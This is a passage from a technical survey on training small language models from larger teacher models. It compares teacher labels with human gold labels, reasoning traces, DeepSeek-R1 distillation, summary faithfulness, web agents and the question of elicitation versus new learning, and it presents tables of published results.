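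Without any real examples in the prompt, accuracy on IMDb film reviews fell from 96.3% to 64.2%. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder language tasks, the student trained without gold labels averaged 78.1, compared with 89.3 for a much larger model trained on them.

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) helped the student learn more from each example by having PaLM, a 540B Google model, explain its answers. The student trains on two tasks for every input, writing the label after one prefix and PaLM's explanation after another, and the two losses are added together. After training it writes only the label, so answering still takes little compute.

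A 220M student trained to predict human labels and to write PaLM's explanations beat the same student trained on the labels alone by 1.1 points on each of two tasks, 2.9 on maths word problems and 6.0 on ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one text follows from another. On one task, a student trained on an eighth of the examples with explanations beat one trained on all of them without. Hsieh and colleagues also tried a version in which PaLM supplied the labels too, and an 11B student beat PaLM's score on three of the four tasks. Even this version needed about ten worked examples per task for PaLM's prompt.

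### Gold labels usually win on classification

Two studies compare the two kinds of label directly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tuned pretrained Llama models on gold labels or the majority vote of ten GPT-4o answers. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, ran a similar test with RoBERTa, a small classifier, and labels from a 7B Qwen model. The table gives accuracy on test examples.

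| Task | Teacher | Gold labels | Teacher labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? (GSM8K) | GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | GPT-4o | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better? (Alpaca) | GPT-4o | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | GPT-4o | 80.5 | 77.0 |
| Is this film review positive? (IMDb) | Qwen 7B | 93.8 | 93.0 |
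| Which category does this product belong to? | Qwen 7B | 96.3 | 92.7 |
| Which political stance does this text take? | Qwen 7B | 83.6 | 71.5 |
| Is this tweet hate speech or merely offensive? | Qwen 7B | 91.1 | 83.9 |

Gold labels gave better results in every row. The near-tie on Alpaca is weak evidence for teacher labels, because each human training label there was one person's opinion, while the test labels were majority votes of four people. The ten-point gap on TruthfulQA probably arises because the benchmark tests common misconceptions, some of which GPT-4o may repeat. The 70B student did much better (90.9) with labels from its own pretrained version than with the teacher's.

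Human labels can also be inaccurate. For the blog-post task, the gold labels came from what the bloggers reported about themselves. Wen and colleagues recruited five people to guess the labels, and their guesses were right on 60% of the test pairs. A student trained on GPT-4o's labels was right 77% of the time, so a team that relied on those annotators would have done better with the teacher.

On easy tasks, small models learn about as well from a larger model's labels as from human ones. *Poodle*, a 2025 paper on replacing large models with small ones, found that a BERT student was competitive with its teacher on IMDb reviews whether it trained on true or model-generated labels. *Poodle* also describes a study by Pangakis and colleagues, who took care to avoid test data that might have been in GPT-4's training set. Small models trained on human labels slightly outperformed GPT-4, and those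 trained on GPT-4's labels nearly matched it.

Teacher labels did produce a larger improvement than human labels in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025). The task is to spot biased patterns of thinking in text, such as assuming the worst, and human experts often disagree about it. In one setting, a model trained on GPT-4's labels improved on its baseline by 33.1%, and one trained on the human labels improved by 16.1%. The researchers credit the greater consistency of GPT-4's labels. But each percentage is relative to its own baseline, and consistent labels are easier to learn whether or not they are correct. The result is stronger evidence that the human labels were noisy than that GPT-4 recognises distorted thinking better than an expert.

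### Where teacher labels fall well short

A student trained on labels from a teacher that is weak at the task can score far lower than one trained on gold labels. On the product categories, Lu and Smith's student scored 66.1% with labels from a 3B teacher, 92.7% with a 7B teacher and 96.3% with gold labels. A larger teacher doesn't always help. On the tweets, the student scored 83.9% with the 7B teacher's labels and 86.9% with the 3B teacher's.

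More teacher-labelled text can't fix this, and Lu and Smith give a short argument for why. Let $g$ be the true probabilities of the labels for a given text, $q$ the teacher's and $p$ the student's. The student's expected error is then approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,q)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]$$

More data shrinks the second term, because the student gets better at copying the teacher. The first term doesn't depend on the student. Suppose one kind of post is hateful 80% of the time, but the teacher assigns a probability of 40%. The first term is then about 0.33 for those posts, however many of them the student reads. In Lu and Smith's experiments, students trained on teacher labels stopped improving earlier than students trained on gold labels.

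Both the teacher and the student did worst on rare classes. On the tweets, accuracy fell by 7 points with the 7B teacher's labels, but macro F1, which gives every class equal weight, fell by 19 (from 75.2 to 56.5). Results also varied more between training runs with teacher labels. Lu and Smith trained each student five times on the political-stance task. Students trained on gold labels gave 82% of test texts the same label every time, compared with 30% for students trained on the 7B teacher's labels.

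An unusual labelling scheme is harder, because even a strong teacher can't know the rules. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, but told a 70B Llama model only to judge which poem was better. The labels it produced for itself were no better than guessing.

The same thing happens less obviously in real datasets. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, November 2026) re-tested 24 published papers by replacing each paper's method with Jev, a commercial model that needs no training and returns a probability for each answer on a list. Šuppa and Kopčan did not train students on Jev's answers, but a student trained that way would probably inherit most of Jev's errors, so the results show where teacher labels are likely to work poorly.

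| Test sets | Jev matched the published method |
|---|---|
| All | 12 of 46 |
| The published method had not trained on the paper's labels | 8 of 8 |
| The published method had trained on the paper's labels | 4 of 38 |
| Two possible labels | 5 of 6 |
| More than 300 possible labels | 0 of 5 |

Jev scored lower on 34 test sets. The most common cause, found in 18 of them, was that annotators had followed a rule that the label's name didn't express. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150.

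Writing these rules into the prompt raised scores by only 2.5 points on average, compared with 14.4 points for a full search over prompts using labelled examples. Large label sets were difficult for a similar reason. Jev had only a name or short description for each of hundreds of categories, while a trained model had been trained on examples of them. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many hard cases, so Jev would probably have scored higher on a random sample of papers.

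They then measured how much 500 gold training labels helped on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short, using a further 376 to 1,000 labels to choose between versions. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on these labels closed a median 97% of the gap between Jev and the published method. Searching for better prompts closed 72%, and fine-tuning a small classifier closed 59%. So a team with an unusual task may gain more from about a thousand human labels than from any number of teacher labels, at least if it can run a 27B model.

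### Teacher-written solutions often beat human ones

The results differ when the student has to write out its reasoning. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, trained three students on 1,000 examples from each of 16 tasks. For maths, they compared the dataset's human-written solutions, the same solutions reworded by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's own solutions. The scores are averages of three runs.

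| Student | Task | Human solutions | Human solutions, reworded | GPT-4o's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 44.2 | 50.2 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 67.8 | 74.2 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH, algebra | 19.4 | 23.8 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH, algebra | 40.4 | 44.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH, algebra | 89.4 | 90.4 | 91.6 |

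Mistral and Llama scored 13 to 18 points higher when trained on the teacher's solutions than on the human ones. For Qwen the difference was two points or less, probably because it was already good at these problems and had little to learn from any of the solutions. The teacher's mistakes had little effect, in line with the filtering results described earlier. An older GPT-4 model got 17.5% of the algebra answers wrong, but removing those examples changed the students' scores by less than a point.

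### Why model-written answers can be easier to learn from

One explanation is that a student finds another model's writing more familiar. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, measured familiarity with perplexity, which is the exponential of the student's average loss per token:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big)$$

Students trained on model-written answers did better than those trained on human ones, particularly on reasoning tasks, and kept more of their ability on other reasoning tasks. Before any fine-tuning, the model-written answers also had lower perplexity, which means they were more predictable to the student. Perplexity is 2 if the student gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1.

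The rewording experiment is a fair test of whether style explains the advantage of GPT-4o's solutions, because GPT-4o was told to keep the human logic and change only the words. For Mistral and Llama, rewording gave between a quarter and a half of the advantage of GPT-4o's own solutions. So style explains part of the gain, but most of it came from how GPT-4o solved the problems. Asking GPT-4o for more detailed steps made little further difference on GSM8K (62.6 against 62.0 for Mistral, 79.7 against 81.6 for Llama).

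Perplexity alone can also be a misleading guide to which text is best for training. When Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o write deliberately repetitive answers, those answers were more predictable to the student than GPT-4o's normal ones. In another case, Mistral scored lower on GSM8K after training on Claude's solutions (59.2) than on GPT-4o's step-by-step ones (62.7), although Claude's had the lower perplexity (1.96 against 2.09).

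They fixed this by showing the student one of its own answers before measuring, so that the score reflects how closely a text matches the student's style. On the tasks where the choice of training text mattered, the correlation between this measure's ranking and the true ranking was 0.42. The measure is useful for choosing between teachers, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Another explanation is that teacher text includes reasoning. Outside maths, most of the datasets contained only answers, so Ren and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answer and had it write the reasoning. This keeps the answer the same and changes only whether the example includes reasoning for it.

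| Task | Mistral: bare answer / with reasoning | Llama: bare answer / with reasoning | Qwen: bare answer / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (counting and arithmetic over a passage) | 64.5 / 72.3 | 74.2 / 79.3 | 66.3 / 79.8 |
| WinoGrande (who or what a sentence refers to) | 73.6 / 71.7 | 76.1 / 69.7 | 73.2 / 70.9 |
| HellaSwag (the likeliest continuation) | 77.2 / 65.9 | 77.2 / 71.2 | 74.0 / 72.2 |

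Reasoning helped on tasks with real intermediate steps and hurt on tasks where the answer is closer to a single judgement. It may also have hurt because GPT-4o was justifying answers it already knew. Other researchers have found that this can make student models worse.

A very small student may not benefit from writing its reasoning before its answer, even on tasks that seem to need reasoning. When Hsieh and colleagues trained a 220M student to write the explanation and then the label in a single output, it scored 43.5 on ANLI, about the same as with human labels alone (43.6). When the student learned to write the explanation as a separate task, it scored 49.6.

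Training on bare answers can also damage other skills. After training on DROP's bare answers, Llama scored 14.4% on GSM8K, compared with 77.6% after training on the same questions with GPT-4o's reasoning. Llama had probably learned to answer without working anything out. But after training on a commonsense multiple-choice task, it did about equally well on GSM8K with either kind of text (79.8% and 77.8%).

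Consistency is the third explanation, and the evidence for it is weaker. Wen and colleagues compared labels that Llama models had produced for themselves with gold labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Models did substantially better with the self-produced labels. The researchers suspect that the errors in those labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, unlike random errors. But they put the labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and the labels came from the student's own model family rather than a separate teacher.

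### Combining teacher text with gold labels

A team that can label some examples by hand can use them to replace the teacher's least reliable labels. Lu and Smith first replaced the labels the 7B teacher was least sure of with gold ones, which didn't raise accuracy on political stance (71.1%, against 71.5% without any replacement). They then had the teacher label each text several times, with different examples in the prompt, and replaced the labels that changed. This raised accuracy to 81.6%, close to the 83.6% from gold labels alone, which suggests that the teacher was often confident and wrong. The second method requires running the teacher several times on each text, and the student's accuracy on the product categories and tweets was still one or two points below the gold-label result.

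Gold labels can also be used after distillation. Turc and colleagues distilled a book-review classifier on unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, and it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on gold labels. After a final round of training on the gold labels, it did about 1.5% better.

Teacher text can still help when human-labelled examples are plentiful. Wang and colleagues added generated examples to the full SuperGLUE training sets and raised an 11B model's average from 89.3 to 90.4, with large gains on tasks that had little data. On COPA, a small test of cause and effect, the score rose from 94.8 to 98.0. When human labels are scarce, teacher labels on real inputs can replace most of them, as they did in Kaddour and Liu's experiment.

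### Labels for testing

A team that trains only on teacher text still needs gold labels to test the student, and a very small set isn't enough. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent examples is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. If a student is right 80% of the time, a test of 100 examples gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is wider than most of the differences between gold and teacher labels above. With 1,000 examples the margin is about 2.5 points.

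Rare classes need more test examples than a random sample provides. If 5% of posts are hateful, a random sample of 500 contains about 25 of them. If the student model catches half of those, the margin of error on that result is about 20 percentage points, so it is better to collect extra examples of rare classes and report their results separately. Where annotators disagree, several people should label each test example, as in the Alpaca test set.

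Researchers may also use human labels to choose between versions of a student. Tang, Lu and Lin did this with the labelled development set, even though they trained their student only on the teacher's scores. Examples used for this choice can't also serve as the final test.

The same gold set can be used to test the teacher before training begins. This costs little, and the teacher's score roughly predicts what a student trained on its labels will reach, although some students do better than their teachers. If the teacher gets 70% and the task needs 90%, the team should improve the prompt, find another teacher or label the training data by hand.

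## Which abilities does the student gain, and which stay behind?

Students trained on teacher text improve most on tasks that require following a procedure or a format, such as solving a maths problem, filling in a structured record or calling a software tool. They improve least at recalling facts they couldn't recall before. They also tend to copy the teacher's confident tone well before they match its accuracy, which is partly why researchers have disagreed about how well the method works.

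### The case that imitation copies only style

In early 2023, several open projects fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim by training students with 1.5B to 13B parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

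The researchers also measured how closely a student's answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. ChatGPT's own answers to the same prompt vary, so the researchers used the similarity between two of them as a rough ceiling.

| Measure | Untrained LLaMA | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
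| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The same training did not improve scores on tests of general knowledge, coding and factual questions, and adding data sometimes lowered them. When asked to compare two reinforcement-learning algorithms, the best student wrote an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was wrong throughout.

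The results were different when the training text matched the test. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Student | Untrained | Trained on broad conversations | Trained on similar questions | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
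| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

The matched questions recovered 36% of the gap for the 7B student and 64% for the 13B one, while the broad conversations widened it by about half. Some of this difference probably comes from answer format. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a student that has learned to answer in paragraphs scores lower. The prompt for the 6,000 matched examples asked for answers of a few words, which suits this scoring. The table therefore probably overstates both how much knowledge the broad conversations destroyed and how much the matched questions added.

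### How DeepSeek-R1's students gained so much on maths

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) seemed to show the opposite. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six pretrained models on about 800,000 answers, mostly long reasoning traces, and used no reinforcement learning on the students.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
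| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 1.5B student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition maths, yet trailed it by 16 points on both science and programming.

DeepSeek did not report the students' scores before training, so we can only estimate what fraction of the gap to the teacher each student closed. When a student scores below its teacher, a higher starting score always lowers this fraction, so it can't exceed the student's final score divided by the teacher's. For the 7B student on AIME, that limit is 70%. An earlier Qwen maths model of the same size scored 7.9%, and using that as the starting score gives an estimate of 66%.

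DeepSeek also trained a 32B model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the 32B student trained on teacher text. So the student learned something from the teacher's answers that a model of the same size did not learn by trial and error, at least with that much training.

The biggest difference from the 2023 experiments is probably the reasoning traces. DeepSeek's examples averaged about 6,100 tokens for maths and 7,400 for code and included the checking and backtracking, whereas ChatGPT's answers were finished explanations. The best evidence that this matters is the OpenThoughts experiment described earlier, in which removing the reconsidered passages from the traces roughly halved the student's score.

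The training text also matched the tests more closely in DeepSeek's work. Three-quarters of its examples were maths or code, as were most of its tests. The 2023 students trained on general conversation, which barely covered the material they were tested on. But they too improved when their training text matched the test, so the two papers' results agree on this point.

The amount of data probably mattered less. DeepSeek's dataset contained about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 29 times as many as the largest 2023 set. But 6,000 short examples helped more on Natural Questions than a large set of conversations did, and the OpenThoughts students improved a lot after training on 31,600 examples.

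The contribution of the starting models is harder to judge. DeepSeek built its 1.5B and 7B students from models that Alibaba had already specialised in maths. That specialisation can't explain most of the result, because a student built from the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B still reached 50.4% on AIME. But Llama 3.1 is much stronger than the LLaMA of 2023, and neither paper trained a 2023 model on long reasoning traces.

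DeepSeek also used reference answers to select its students' training text, keeping only the reasoning answers that matched. The earlier comparisons of checked and unchecked text suggest that this filtering changed the scores by only a few points.

*ReJump* (2025) reports that distilled models had a lower success rate than their base models on the solutions they tried, but got more final answers right because they generated more solutions, and more varied ones. This suggests that much of the gain came from learning to try again rather than from making fewer mistakes.

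Training on maths answers does not always help. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, trained 24 students of 1.5B to 4B parameters on three teachers' answers to maths prompts, and only 19 improved on their base models. For all 19, the researchers could identify the teacher from how much training had raised the probability the student assigned to the teacher's text.

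### Classification, extraction and tool calls

The strongest claims for small students concern narrow tasks. *Machine Learning Without Data* (Golebiowski, Gryka and colleagues) describes a system that starts from a written task description and 10 to 50 labelled seed examples. A teacher writes about 10,000 more examples, rule-based filters discard the malformed or repetitive ones, and a student with 3 to 4 billion parameters trains on the rest and the seeds. With a 70B Llama teacher, the 3B student matched or beat the teacher on nine of ten tasks. With a 120B teacher, a 4B student did so on seven of eight.

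These are some of the 3B student's results, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Untrained | Trained on seeds only | Trained on seeds and teacher text | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding personal data in text | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Answering from supplied documents | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Ordering a pizza through a software tool | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Classifying questions by type | – | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
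| Sorting bank customers' messages | – | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Where the table has a base score, the gap recovered is above 100%, but there are good reasons to discount that figure. All eight authors work for Distil Labs, the company that built the system, and they don't report how many test examples they used. The teacher ran with a fixed prompt and a few examples, so better prompting might have raised its score. The tool-calling test requires an exact match, which favours a student that has seen thousands of examples in the right format.

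Golebiowski and colleagues explain the students' lead partly by saying that their filters remove the teacher's mistakes. But the filters check length, format, similarity to other examples and whether the output fits the required structure, not whether an answer is right. Their other explanation, that a student can devote all its capacity to one task, is more convincing.

Much of the students' performance also came from the seeds. On product categories, a student trained on the seeds alone scored 0.88, compared with 0.91 when the teacher's examples were added. Both students fell short of their teachers on the bank messages, which have 77 possible labels. This fits the earlier finding that large label sets are hard to convey through names and descriptions. Nvidia's students also fell well short of their teacher at small sizes on financial headlines, which have 35 categories.

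So a 3–4B student can probably match a much larger model on a well-defined task with few labels, but this doesn't mean it has gained the larger model's general ability. The independent comparisons in the previous section are a better guide for a typical project. In those comparisons, students trained on teacher labels often did worse than students trained on gold labels.

### Summaries and faithfulness

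Summarising mixes form with content, and Chaganti scored the two separately. The student was a 0.6B model, and three judge models checked its summaries of 93 news articles. These are the percentages of summaries that passed some of the checks:

| Check | Untrained | Trained | Teacher | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right length | 69.9 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 92% |
| Suitable opening | 80.6 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 91% |
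| Specific takeaway | 37.6 | 68.5 | 89.2 | 60% |
| States the article's main point | 80.6 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 38% |
| Faithful to the article | 69.9 | 73.1 | 95.7 | 12% |

The student learned the form of a good summary almost completely, but it made things up nearly as often as before. Giving the untrained model two or three worked examples in its prompt improved faithfulness more (82.8%) than training did.

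The student did worst on short articles. On the 71 longer ones, 79% of its summaries were faithful, up from 72% before training. On the 22 short ones, the rate fell from 64% to 55%. With little source material, the student filled its summaries with specific-sounding details. One summary described a presidency as an "Obama-style conflict", a comparison that was not in the article.

Chaganti trained the same student on text from each of three teachers. The summary score is the percentage of all checks passed, and label accuracy is agreement with the judges on five labels, such as the article's sentiment.

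| Teacher | Teacher's summary score | Student's summary score | Student's faithfulness, short articles | Student's label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.3 | 64 | 47.9 |
| 8B reasoning model | 88.6 | 75.1 | 55 | 55.3 |
| 8B ordinary model | 68.8 | 56.9 | 74 | 57.8 |
| 120B model, with extra synthetic data | – | 71.0 | 36 | 66.3 |

No teacher was best at everything. Chaganti attributes the large difference in summary scores between the two 8B teachers to one of them being a reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But the 0.6B students trained only on final answers, not on reasoning. Since the reasoning model's own summaries scored 20 points higher, a simpler explanation is that its students learned from better summaries. One teacher of each kind isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The faithfulness figures for short articles are also uncertain because there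 were so few such articles, and the 120B teacher's student comes from a single training run.

Training barely helped with one label, the article's tone. The student's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 34.1%, while the teacher scored 77.4%. The untrained model reached 74.7% when given a few examples in the prompt. Results also varied widely between training runs, from 11.8% to 58.1%. A developer should therefore try prompting before training, and test each output field separately.

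### Factual recall

Facts are hard to pass on through text because a student can only learn the ones in its training examples. A habit like checking one's work appears in thousands of those examples, but a particular footballer's birthplace might appear in one or none.

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) tested DeepSeek's 32B student on three sets of questions that depend on stored knowledge. The student did consistently worse than a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, and in several cases worse than the ordinary models from the same family. A common failure was to write "Wait…", as the teacher does when it changes course, and then keep the original guess. The student had learned the form of self-correction, but it didn't help on these questions.

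Golebiowski and colleagues trained a 4B student on questions that its teacher wrote from supplied passages. The system then removed the passages, so the student learned their contents. Answering without access to any documents, the student scored 0.71, up from 0.26 before training and well above its teacher's 0.52. This training method is a good way to put a known body of facts into a small model. The result looks like a counterexample, but it is little evidence about how much of the teacher's own knowledge passes on.

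Fine-tuning can also make it harder for a model to recall what it already knows. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on questions from one domain, a model's score on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz, fell from 65.0 to 44.0, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. The model could still recognise right answers but often failed to produce them. The study used ordinary domain data, but training on teacher text uses the same loss and could have the same effect. A developer who only runs multiple-choice tests would miss the decline.

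Gudibande and colleagues also argue that if the teacher's answers contain facts the student doesn't have, training on them may teach the student to produce plausible guesses. They did not test this directly.

### Long tasks with tools

Agents have to make many decisions in a row, and an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) studies small web agents, which complete tasks such as online shopping by operating a browser. The teacher was GPT-5.5, and the researchers had access only to its text. At each step the agent writes its reasoning, a plan and notes to itself, followed by one action such as a click.

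The usual method is to train on recordings of the teacher completing tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each student completed on TimeWarp, a set of self-contained websites.

| Training | Qwen 4B | Qwen 9B | Gemma E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Teacher's actions only | 9.7 | 12.3 | 19.4 |
| Teacher's reasoning and actions | 29.8 | 25.2 | 29.4 |
| Ishmam and Marino's method (WebKD) | 41.1 | 34.6 | 39.8 |
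| (Teacher) | 70.9 | 70.9 | 70.9 |

Training on recordings with reasoning closed 35–41% of the gap, and WebKD raised this to 48–57%. As with maths, students learned much more when the training text included the reasoning.

WebKD starts from the student that trained on the recordings and works as follows:

1. The student attempts the training tasks, and an automatic check sorts successes from failures.
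2. The teacher reads each failed attempt and finds the first step that put it on the wrong path.
3. From that step on, the teacher rewrites the student's reasoning and action at each page the student actually visited. It sees examples of the student's successful attempts and imitates their style.
4. The student trains on the corrected attempts.

Imitating the student's style matters because the teacher's own phrasing is very improbable to the student. The ordinary loss is largest on improbable tokens, so much of the training would go into copying the teacher's wording. The action, which is the part that fixes the mistake, accounts for only a few percent of the loss. Ishmam and Marino tested this with the 4B student by changing who wrote the corrections and in whose style:

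| Source of the corrections | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Teacher, in the student's style | 41.1 |
| Teacher, in its own style | 33.0 |
| Teacher, reworded afterwards by the student | 25.9 |
| Student | 24.3 |
| Teacher takes over at the mistake and finishes the task | 17.5 |

The student started at 29.8%. The teacher's corrections added about 3 points when written in the teacher's own style, little more than the standard error of 2.7, and 11 points when written in the student's style. The teacher's skill still mattered, since the student reached only 26.9% when a 27B Qwen model wrote the corrections.

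They also changed the loss to give more weight to the reasoning that affects the action. For each passage $s$ in the corrected reasoning $r$, they measured

$$\Delta_s=\log P(a^*\mid h,\,r)-\log P(a^*\mid h,\,r\text{ without }s)$$

where $a^*$ is the corrected action, $h$ is what the student had seen so far, and $P$ is the student's probability. If the student gives the right click a probability of 0.6 with the passage and 0.3 without it, $\Delta_s$ is about 0.69, and the passage gets a high weight. A passage that changes only the wording gets a low one. A further penalty keeps the student's reasoning close to how it wrote before. With the ordinary loss and no penalty, the student scored 36.3%, so these changes to the loss added about 5 points.

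The 4B student kept its gains on five versions of the websites that it hadn't trained on, completing 35–39% of tasks. On the live web, every method completed less than 8% of tasks. WebKD also needs websites that the researchers can replay exactly and an automatic test of success, which most real websites don't offer.

### Instructions and confidence

Students seem to learn to follow instructions easily. Gudibande and colleagues' models often strayed from the request before training but kept to it afterward. They also wrote less toxic text, because they had learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. If the instruction is only about format, a developer may not need to train the model. Training raised the share of valid structured output from Chaganti's student from 92.5% to 100%, but software that restricts the untrained model to valid output also achieved 100%.

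The evidence is less encouraging for calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right), although few of these studies measure it directly. After training on ChatGPT's answers, students sounded authoritative 98% of the time without becoming more accurate. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) examines a related ability, how closely a model's behaviour tracks how hard people find a problem. The average correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.53 for the base models and 0.34 for the distilled ones, so training moved the students away from the teacher. The drop is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Nvidia's finance study directly measured the error in students' probabilities. The error was lowest for text-trained students that saw only labels, so the problem may be smaller for short labels.

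Chaganti trained the student three times and used agreement between the runs' labels as a substitute for a confidence score. When all three runs agreed on an article's sentiment, they were right 77.6% of the time, and when they disagreed, accuracy was 50%. The method failed for the label describing how deeply an article treats its subject, where the runs were less accurate when they agreed (44.4%) than when they didn't (52.6%).

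### Gains and losses outside the training data

Training on one subject can raise scores in others. Yu and colleagues trained four students only on maths problems, then tested them on science, programming and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Each cell gives the score before and after training with the standard loss on correct answers.

| Student | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
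|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28.1 → 35.3 | 14.4 → 21.3 | 8.9 → 13.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.1 → 52.9 | 16.2 → 29.6 | 19.8 → 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.9 → 42.3 | 24.5 → 32.7 | 17.7 → 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.2 → 50.6 | 27.2 → 24.0 | 5.6 → 29.4 |

Eleven of the twelve scores rose, but not all of the gain is better reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and two of the untrained students scored well below that. They probably often failed to give a readable answer, and maths training may have taught them to finish with one.

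Skills carried over much less in *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which trained students on a very specific task, finding a hidden rule by proposing tests. Psychologists use this puzzle to study confirmation bias. One 8B student learned from the same model given a prompt that improved its testing. On a related puzzle, the untrained model succeeded 32% of the time, the trained student 34%, and the model with the prompt 40%. The training also did little harm to school maths, as GSM8K scores changed by at most 2%.

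Whether the student keeps an old ability seems to depend partly on what the new text teaches it to leave out. As the previous section described, Llama did far worse on school maths after training on answers alone than after training on the same questions with written reasoning. A developer can detect such losses by running the same open-ended tests before and after training, including on subjects the teacher's text didn't cover.

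## Does the student learn something new, or show what it could already do?

A student's score can rise after training on teacher text because the text taught it something new, or because the text led it to use an ability it already had from pretraining, which researchers call elicitation. The difference matters to a developer because a few hundred examples may be enough to elicit an existing ability, but adding more won't help much if pretraining never gave the student that ability.

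Scores before and after training can't tell the two apart. Other evidence can:

- **The amount of text.** A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so a large gain from so few suggests elicitation.
- **The starting model.** If the text only elicits, it should do little for a student with weaker pretraining.
- **The untrained model's limits.** If it can reach the same score through more attempts or a nudge to its internal activations, the ability was already there.
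- **Material the student can't have seen.** A student that learns invented facts, or starts from random parameters, must have learned something new.

### Large gains from about a thousand solutions

The best-known evidence that the student shows what it could already do comes from two experiments on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a Google Gemini reasoning model answer 59,000 questions, mostly in maths. They trained the student on 1,000 of the results, favouring varied, difficult questions with long reasoning traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 817 maths problems picked from tens of millions. Human experts wrote some of the solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 and other models wrote the rest.

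| Experiment | AIME 2024, before → after | MATH-500, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| s1, 1,000 examples | 26.7 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 92.6 |
| LIMO, 817 examples | 16.5 → 57.1 | 79.4 → 94.8 |

The Gemini teacher scored 60.0 on AIME 2024, so the s1 student closed 70% of the gap between the untrained model and the teacher. The two papers report different AIME scores for the same untrained model, probably because one used the single most likely answer to each question and the other averaged the scores of 16 sampled answers. The ten-point difference is only three of the 30 problems.

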